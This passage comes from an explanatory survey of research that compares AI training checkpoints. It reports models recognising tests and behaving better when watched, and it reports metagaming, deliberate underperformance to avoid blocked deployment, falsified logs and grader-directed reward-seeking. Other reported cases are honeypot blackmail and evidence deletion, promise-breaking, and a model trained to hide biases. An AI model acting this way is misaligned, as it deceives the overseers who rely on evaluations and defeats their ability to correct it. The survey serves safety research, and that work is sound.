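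The formula assumes the model saw each example once between checkpoints, and that training used plain gradient descent rather than Adam. Unusual examples with very large gradients can get scores that are too high. The checkpoint version also gives two identical examples the same score, even if one came early in training and the other late. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that this can be an advantage, because it brings the score closer to the example's expected influence over many possible data orders.

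A TracIn score is a gradient-based approximation, like the estimated effects of crosscoder features. It doesn't show what would have happened without the example. If the model can learn the same thing from a thousand other examples, removing one may change nothing, whatever its score. To measure the actual effect, researchers have to change the data and retrain the model.

### Tracing a behaviour to preference pairs

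Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and their collaborators did this using open data and checkpoints from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) compares the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model before and after DPO. The later checkpoint complied in 7.6% of responses to 120 harmful requests that ended with a harmless instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". The earlier checkpoint almost never complied with such requests.

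DPO had used 378,341 preference pairs, each with an accepted and a rejected answer. To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri ran both checkpoints' answers to a prompt through the earlier checkpoint and subtracted the average activations:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar{a}(\text{new answer}) - \bar{a}(\text{old answer})$$

They did the same for every preference pair, subtracting the rejected answer's activations from the accepted answer's. A high cosine similarity between the two differences suggests that the pair pushed the model towards the new behaviour. They first plotted the similarities as a heatmap, with prompts as rows and preference pairs as columns. Grouping similar rows and columns revealed the harmful behaviour without anyone specifying it in advance, although a person still had to interpret the groups.

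The main ranking used the average of the behaviour vectors from 150 prompts. Adding this average vector to the earlier checkpoint's activations raised its rate of harmful answers to such prompts from 0% to 29%, which shows that the vector can produce the behaviour. In many of the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

They then retrained the model from the earlier checkpoint with 30,000 pairs changed:

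| Change to the preference data | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| 30,000 random pairs removed | 6.7% |
| 30,000 highest-ranked pairs removed | 2.9% |
| Answers swapped in 30,000 random pairs | 5.0% |
| Answers swapped in the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 1.7% |

These are forked runs, and they are strong evidence that the highest-ranked pairs helped cause the behaviour. The random controls matter most for swapping, because swapping the answers in random pairs already cut harmful responses by about 35%, compared with 78% for the highest-ranked pairs. Swapping also lowered scores on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%, while removing pairs did not.

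The ranking was less useful for small changes. When Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs, a gradient-based method and a ranking by another language model both worked better. They tested only one harmful behaviour in one model family. Their error estimates cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. Removing different numbers of random pairs gave rates from 6.7% to 8.2%, a rough guide to how much the runs vary.

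### Predicting the change before training

In a second project, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what preference training would change before running it. Before training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Dolci, Ai2's preference dataset for Olmo 3, they passed the dataset's answers through a sparse autoencoder and looked for groups of features more active in the accepted answers than in the rejected ones. After DPO, they measured how much each group had changed in the model's own answers.

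Predictions for the dataset as a whole accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes ($R^2 = 0.9$), and predictions for particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%. This shows that the data are a good guide to what the model will learn. But accurate predictions don't prove that any particular feature caused a change, because features often occur together. If the accepted answers contain both more links and more headings, either could have caused a shift towards longer answers.

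For a test with a known cause, Bhalla and colleagues planted unwanted traits in the data. In one case, they changed the answers to 5% of the prompts so that they mentioned goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses on a set of standard tests. They tried four remedies:

- removing the tokens that taught the trait;
- subtracting a score for the trait from the training reward;
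- adding a prompt during training that asked for the trait, so that the model had less reason to adopt it when the prompt was absent;
- adding the trait's direction to the activations during training, for the same reason.

All four reduced the goblins. Removing tokens worked less well for diffuse traits, such as cheerfulness, which don't depend on particular words.

The researchers also used the method to find problems that nobody had planted. Training on Dolci made the model more willing to answer harmful requests presented as fiction, and they traced this to pairs where the accepted answer went along with the story. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, correcting the data prevented the loss of safety and preserved the gains in general performance. Ai2 quotes one of the researchers, Leon Bergen, as saying that the open pipeline let them change one component and measure the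 effect against the official Olmo checkpoints.

Goodfire's changes only partly fixed two other problems. The trained model invented more web links when people asked for help with sensitive topics, and it flattered people who asked nonsensical questions about physics. The examples Goodfire identified may be only part of the cause, or its changes may have been too weak to cancel the examples' effect.

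## What has comparing checkpoints shown about safety-relevant traits in post-training?

AI companies compare checkpoints of their models before release, partly to find out whether post-training changed traits such as honesty, flattery or willingness to sabotage someone's work. They publish some of the results in system cards, the reports on abilities and safety tests that accompany new models. Safety results are harder to interpret than results for grammar or arithmetic, because a later checkpoint that behaves better in a test may have become safer or may have become better at recognising tests.

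### Claude Sonnet 4.5 early and late in post-training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a comparison between an early post-training checkpoint and the final model. The researchers took four steps:

1. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of one checkpoint from post-training.
2. They checked that it also worked on other checkpoints, where its reconstruction error and the number of active features stayed stable.
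3. They ran several sets of texts through the early and final checkpoints and averaged each feature's activation over all the tokens.
4. They ranked the features by how much their averages had risen or fallen, and labelled the top ones by looking at the texts that activate them.

Four of the sets contained honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, such as blackmailing someone or deleting evidence. Features for fake or fictional material were among the ten that rose most on these sets. A feature for fake or suspicious content ranked first on two, third on another and fifth on the last. Features for machine-generated text and for discussions of AI safety also rose.

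On one set, Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts, so the rise there can't come from features responding to the model's own words, such as "this looks like a test". Features hardly changed on one control set, which contained pretraining documents. On the other, which contained ordinary chat questions, the biggest changes were mostly in features for conversation formatting.

The choice of features calls for some caution because Anthropic picked out the ones that seemed relevant to recognising tests. Feature ID numbers run past a million, and the top-ten lists also include features for word fragments, JavaScript code and colons in data files. The same feature appears near the top of all four lists, which is more convincing than its rank on any one of them.

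Because Anthropic used a single fixed dictionary, the comparison could also miss new features or make rotated ones seem weaker.

Some of the changes suggest a real improvement. A feature for harmful, mystical-sounding AI characters became less active on the honeypots, as did one for prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by describing misaligned AIs. On a test of flattery, features for factual explanation became more active, which fits the model's lower flattery on other tests.

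### How recognising tests can look like improvement

Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of test scenarios as tests. It misbehaves at a rate $m_r$ when it recognises one and $m_u$ when it doesn't. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then

$$M = r\,m_r + (1-r)\,m_u$$

If $m_r$ is 0 and $m_u$ is 10% at both checkpoints, but $r$ rises from 20% to 80%, the measured rate falls from 8% to 2%. Yet the model would behave exactly as before in any real situation it didn't mistake for a test.

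This effect could be large in Sonnet 4.5's results. On 100 honeypot prompts, the final model called the situation a test more than 80% of the time and never took a misaligned action. The early checkpoint mentioned tests less often and sometimes misbehaved.

Setting aside every response that mentions a test wouldn't solve the problem, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for signs of this with a method called logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the differences between two models. Logits are the scores that a model turns into probabilities for the next token. The amplified scores are

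$$\text{amplified} = \text{later} + \alpha\,(\text{later} - \text{earlier})$$

As a simplified example, suppose a response either opens by calling the scenario a test or doesn't, and the log-odds of that opening are −6 for the earlier model and −4 for the later one. With $\alpha = 1$, the amplified log-odds are −2. These log-odds correspond to probabilities of 0.2%, 1.8% and 12%, so amplification makes a rare behaviour easy to see in a small sample.

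Amplifying the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4, made mentions of testing more common and often moved them earlier in the response. It also made the model blunter with users who had their facts wrong. The method is good at finding what changed between two models, but the amplified rates don't show how often the unamplified model recognises a test without saying so.

### Inhibiting the features

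Anthropic tested whether recognition affects behaviour by pushing the model's activations away from directions that seemed to represent recognition. Ten of the 14 directions came from SAE features. The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

| Scenarios | Normal responses that mention a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, highest under inhibition |
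|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

All 14 directions reduced mentions of testing on the synthetic honeypots, but only some of them produced misaligned actions. As a control, Anthropic pushed the activations away from ten random SAE features with the same strength. This reduced mentions less and produced no misaligned actions, so the original effects are unlikely to come from the strength of the disturbance alone. The control matches the SAE features better than it matches the prompt pairs, because Anthropic didn't scale the prompt-pair directions to the same length.

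The numbers are small. If the responses were independent samples, a difference between 0 and 8 misaligned actions in 100 would have a p-value of about 0.007. But that was the largest of 14 effects, and a Bonferroni correction raises the p-value to about 0.09. I think the stronger evidence is that several of the chosen directions produced some misbehaviour while none of the random ones did.

Another possible explanation, which Anthropic notes, is that the intervention simply damaged the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the normal model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. The inhibited model went through its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should.

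Repeating the experiment on an earlier checkpoint did the most to separate the two explanations. In that checkpoint, inhibition almost always cut mentions of testing to zero, and misaligned actions rose more than in the final model, sometimes above Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 also improved in ways that don't depend on recognising tests. That seems likely, but inhibition only reduced mentions in the final model, so some of its better behaviour could come from recognition that the intervention failed to suppress.

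The same features were poor predictors of whether a single response would be aligned. Anthropic collected ten responses to each of the 100 honeypot prompts, this time from the early checkpoint, because the final model gave too few responses that didn't mention a test. Among the early checkpoint's responses that didn't mention one, the features separated aligned from misaligned responses only slightly better than chance. They did even worse when Anthropic measured them on the prompts alone.

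Features that predict misbehavior poorly could still have a large average effect. A feature that is strongly active on every honeypot might make the model more careful on all of them, but it can't explain why the model misbehaves on one honeypot and not another. Still, the result means nobody could use these features to tell which responses would be safe.

Anthropic thinks that growing recognition of tests probably accounts for part of the improvement over training, but says it doesn't understand the mechanism. It also notes that the effect doesn't require strategic deception, since recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. Even under the most effective inhibition, Sonnet 4.5 took misaligned actions less often than Sonnet 4, whose rate was about 11% on the synthetic honeypots and over 40% on research sabotage.

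### The 2026 system cards and the choice of checkpoint

Anthropic continued this work in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which analyzes how post-training affected rule-breaking actions and describes large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning. Anthropic also looked for cases where the model represented its grader, the process that scores its answers, without mentioning it.

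Results from later cards suggest why developers monitor training itself and don't only test the finished model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, summarise two of them:

- **Claude Opus 4.8.** Early checkpoints speculated in writing about what a grader would check. Anthropic's activation monitor also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't either.
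- **Claude Fable 5.** Probes could tell from the activations whether a training task was easy to cheat on, and this distinction grew during training. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

The Fable 5 result goes further than a probe curve, because the steering experiment shows that the grader representation affected what the model did.

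Readers of these cards need to check which checkpoint each finding concerns. The Mythos Preview card says its evaluations use the final checkpoint unless stated otherwise, but some of the most worrying actions it describes came from early internal versions. Those actions are evidence about what training can produce, and they may overstate the problem in the final model. They still matter because companies use early versions internally. Anthropic, for example, gave staff wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview after a 24-hour alignment review.

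To assess Sonnet 4.5's dangerous abilities, Anthropic tested several checkpoints and used the highest score any of them achieved. The maximum of several noisy scores tends to be too high. That bias is sensible in a safety assessment, where underestimating a danger is worse than overestimating it, but the maximum would be a bad measure of how an ability changed over training.

### Dictionaries and directions that track a trait

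A single dictionary, like the one for Sonnet 4.5, can't adapt to changes in the model. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic proposed an alternative in 2024 called stage-wise model diffing, which fine-tunes the dictionary along with the model. Fine-tuning changes two things at once, the model and the kind of text it processes, so the method separates them by training four dictionaries:

| | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
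|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary text** | Starting dictionary | Only the model has changed |
| **Fine-tuning text** | Only the text has changed | Both have changed |

The researchers train dictionaries along both routes from the first to the last, initializing each new dictionary from the previous one, and measure how far each feature's decoder vector rotates at each step. If, for example, a feature's cosine similarity with its starting direction is 0.95 when only the text changes but 0.4 when the model changes, its rotation mostly reflects the fine-tuned model, so the feature is worth examining.

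Bricken and colleagues tried this on models they had deliberately given a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, so they knew what to look for, which nobody does in ordinary post-training. Features can also rotate without changing their meaning, as they do for much of pretraining, so a large rotation only identifies a candidate.

Persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced in 2025, suit cases where the researcher already has a trait in mind. The vector for flattery, for example, is the difference between two average activations:

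$$v = \bar{a}(\text{flattering responses}) - \bar{a}(\text{other responses})$$

To measure drift during fine-tuning, the researcher takes the average activation at checkpoint $c$, subtracts the average at the start and computes how much of the difference lies along $v$:

$$\text{drift}_c = \frac{(\bar{a}_c - \bar{a}_0)\cdot v}{\|v\|}$$

If the average activation moves from (1, 0) to (1.6, 2) and the trait vector $v$ points along the first axis, the drift along $v$ is 0.6. The total movement is about 2.1, so most of it is unrelated to the trait. In fine-tuning experiments, models that drifted further along a trait's vector generally showed more of the trait afterwards.

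Like a probe trained on an earlier checkpoint, the drift score can fail if the model later represents the trait in another direction. The vector may also capture features that correlate with the trait. For example, if flattering responses are usually longer, a model that learns to write longer answers could seem to drift towards flattery.

A small comparison of three post-training stages shows that one trait can look different inside a model at different times. The first stage trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 on documents about biases in a reward model, a model that scores answers during training. The second stage taught the Llama model to exploit those biases, and the third taught it to resist questions about them.

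The comparison measured how much more active an SAE feature was on responses that hid the biases than on responses that admitted them. For a feature linked to politely deflecting questions, the difference was about 0 after the first stage, −0.005 after the second and 0.040 after the third. For another feature that seemed to signal hiding, it was 0.049 after the first stage, 0.005 after the second and 0.017 after the third. A monitor that relied on this other feature could have worked after the first stage but missed most of the signal after the second.

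This evidence is only suggestive, because the features came from an earlier search for differences in the finished deceptive model, which favours features that are strong at the end of training. The model also processed the same prewritten responses at all three stages, so the scores measure how it represented that text at each stage, not how often it would have hidden anything.

### When models stop mentioning the grader

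Models trained with reinforcement learning often write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search this text at successive checkpoints. In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya did this for a part of the o3 model's training that focused on capabilities and came before any safety training.

On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of training included no alignment tasks. On capability tests, that share stayed at zero. A broader category, which OpenAI calls metagaming, rose on both kinds of test. It covers any reasoning about scoring or oversight from outside the scenario, such as whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its code.

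In a test called Log Falsification, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the model wasn't simply reasoning more. Incentives also mattered. In one test, the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose, and its talk of being evaluated rose during training. This talk didn't rise when the researchers reversed the rule so that low scores would block deployment.

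Counting these remarks was difficult because the vocabulary changed. Late in training, words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly referred to oversight outside the scenario. The researchers found this only by reading many responses. A search for a fixed list of words would have missed some of the late remarks or counted harmless early uses of the same words, so its counts would not have been comparable across checkpoints (a lack of measurement invariance).

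More metagaming didn't consistently come with better or worse behaviour. Nor did it change in the same direction on every test between the last of these checkpoints and the released o3:

| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Doing badly on purpose to avoid a penalty | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

On Log Falsification, the released model almost never falsified the logs. It may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may still have been responding to the presence of oversight without writing about it. OpenAI says it can't yet tell which. The checkpoints from before safety training are especially useful here because their reasoning is still visible in the text, so researchers can use them to test new detection methods.

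Training can also change what a measure based on written reasoning detects. Suppose a developer accidentally applies a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Across 1,000 tasks, the checkpoint before the penalty takes 200 shortcuts and openly discusses 180 of them. The later checkpoint takes 120 and discusses 60.

A count of openly discussed shortcuts depends on two things:

$$\text{discussed shortcuts} = \text{shortcuts taken} \times \text{share mentioned}$$

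In this example the second factor falls from 90% to 50%, so the counts before and after are not comparable. Openly discussed shortcuts fall by 67%, but the total falls by only 40%, and unmentioned shortcuts triple from 20 to 60. A researcher who compared the two checkpoints by searching their reasoning for shortcuts would overestimate the improvement and miss the increase in hidden ones. OpenAI warns of a similar risk with metagaming, since training against a model's written reasoning may make the model better at avoiding detection.

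### Reward-seeking across o3's checkpoints

A different approach is to change what the model has learned about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, used this to study reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend can behave identically during training, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They behave differently only when the grader seems to reward something the developers don't intend.

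The method, called contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning, creates that conflict in four steps:

1. Choose a feature of the model's code that can go either way, such as whether it builds lists with a loop or with a one-line expression.
2. Write thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and training manuals, in which the grader prefers one option and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority might be users or OpenAI's leadership.
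3. Fine-tune one copy of the checkpoint on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often they choose the first option.

If $R_1$ is the rate in the copy whose documents say that the grader prefers the first option, and $R_2$ is the rate in the other copy, the gap is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

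A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Log-odds help because a rate already near 0 or 1 can't get much closer to that limit.

The second authority is essential. In early experiments with only one, the models treated its preference as a clue to what others wanted. A model might choose one-line expressions because it inferred that users would like them too, which isn't reward-seeking. Making the two authorities conflict directly removes this explanation.

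Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to rise over the o3 run, though the trend varied between evaluations. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

Højmark and colleagues then replaced the coding style with a question of honesty. In this test, the model explicitly promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to finish a task. The table shows how often two checkpoints broke the promise:

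| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Each percentage is based on about 300 responses, so sampling error can't explain such a large difference between the checkpoints. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what the documents said about the grader.

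On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, explicit reasoning about the grader appeared in 30 to 32% of responses from both early and late checkpoints. These tests differed from the honesty test, so the comparison between them is loose, but it suggests that a model's behaviour can become more sensitive to the grader even if explicit reasoning about the grader does not become more common.

At the early checkpoint, both versions of the documents also had the side effect of reducing promise-breaking well below its rate before the fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. Because this affects both copies of the model, the gap between their rates is a better measure than either rate alone.

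A later checkpoint may absorb the documents more fully, which is a harder problem. Suppose a model has a slight, constant preference for the grader, and the gap equals the strength of that preference multiplied by how well the model applies what it read. If a later checkpoint applied the documents twice as well, the gap would double even though the preference hadn't changed. The comparisons between other authorities don't rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would show a gap near zero however well it had absorbed the documents. Comparing checkpoints that apply the documents equally well would help. Højmark and colleagues report that recall of the documents was low on some tasks.

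They validated the measure on models whose preferences they had set. When they trained models to please one particular authority, the method correctly identified that authority on a set of short Python tasks. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a separate check on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. For one coding feature, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b. It rose far less in a cheating version of Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's judgment that this model had taken to cheating less strongly.

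The evidence that o3 became more reward-seeking during this run is fairly strong. But it comes from a single run and from checkpoints without safety training, so it doesn't show how reward-seeking the released o3 was.

### How a trait can spread without earning reward

Reinforcement learning can also make a trait more common when the reward does not depend on it. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average value of a trait across generations.

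Give each response $a$ to a prompt $x$ a score $s$ for some trait, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level $T$ is the average score over the responses that the model produces. Between two checkpoints, the probability of each response changes by a factor $\omega$, its later probability divided by its earlier one. The change in the trait level is then

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

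The first term, selection, is positive when flattering responses become more likely. The second, transmission, measures how much the same response's score changes between checkpoints. If the score depends only on the text, it doesn't change and this term is zero.

Suppose half of a model's responses are correct. Of the correct ones 30% are flattering, and of the wrong ones 10% are, so the trait level is 20%. Training rewards only correctness. One update multiplies the probability of every correct response by 1.2 and of every wrong response by 0.8. The new level is

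$$0.5 \times 0.3 \times 1.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.22$$

Flattery has risen by two percentage points, which equals the covariance between $\omega$ and $s$. If training continued this way until all the responses were correct, flattery would reach 30%, even though it was never rewarded.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a suggested answer in the prompt, and training rewarded correct answers whether or not they matched the suggestion. The share of suggestions that were right varied across runs, from 10% to 90%. To measure flattery, they gave each checkpoint questions with wrong suggestions and checked whether changing the suggestion shifted the model's answer towards the new one.

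Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. The changes calculated from the equation closely matched those the researchers measured directly over 100 updates, with three seeds for each condition.

This agreement mainly shows that a modest sample of responses is enough to estimate the terms of the Price equation, because the equation follows from the definitions and has to hold if the estimates are accurate. The equation doesn't forecast the change in a trait, since computing $\omega$ requires the later checkpoint. A positive covariance also doesn't show why flattering responses gained probability. The runs with different suggestions are better evidence of the cause, because the researchers changed the link between the suggestion and the reward, and the trait changed with it.

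Internal traits are harder to analyze because the transmission term may not be zero. If a feature's direction rotates between checkpoints, the same response gets a different score along the old direction. Soubki and colleagues avoided this by training only the layers above the one they measured, which keeps that layer's activations fixed for a given text. This is a sensible way to isolate selection, but ordinary post-training usually changes all the layers.

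Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a related framework, trait selection decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026). It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of a misaligned trait. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement-learning setups.

The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The rise in reward-seeking across o3's checkpoints fits that prediction, but a single run can't test it because the amount of training and the variety of tasks may both have grown. A fairer test would start several runs from one checkpoint, with equal computation but different mixtures of tasks, and measure reward-seeking in each.

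### Who can examine the checkpoints

Outsiders could repeat few of these studies, because the companies don't publish the intermediate checkpoints of their leading models. OpenAI has begun to give some access, and signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will examine selected training checkpoints to assess, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to undermine their developers. METR, an independent evaluator, will sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far and look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed.

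The blogger welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The projects are short, each has a fixed scope, and OpenAI limits whom the assessors can talk to. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect what readers can check.
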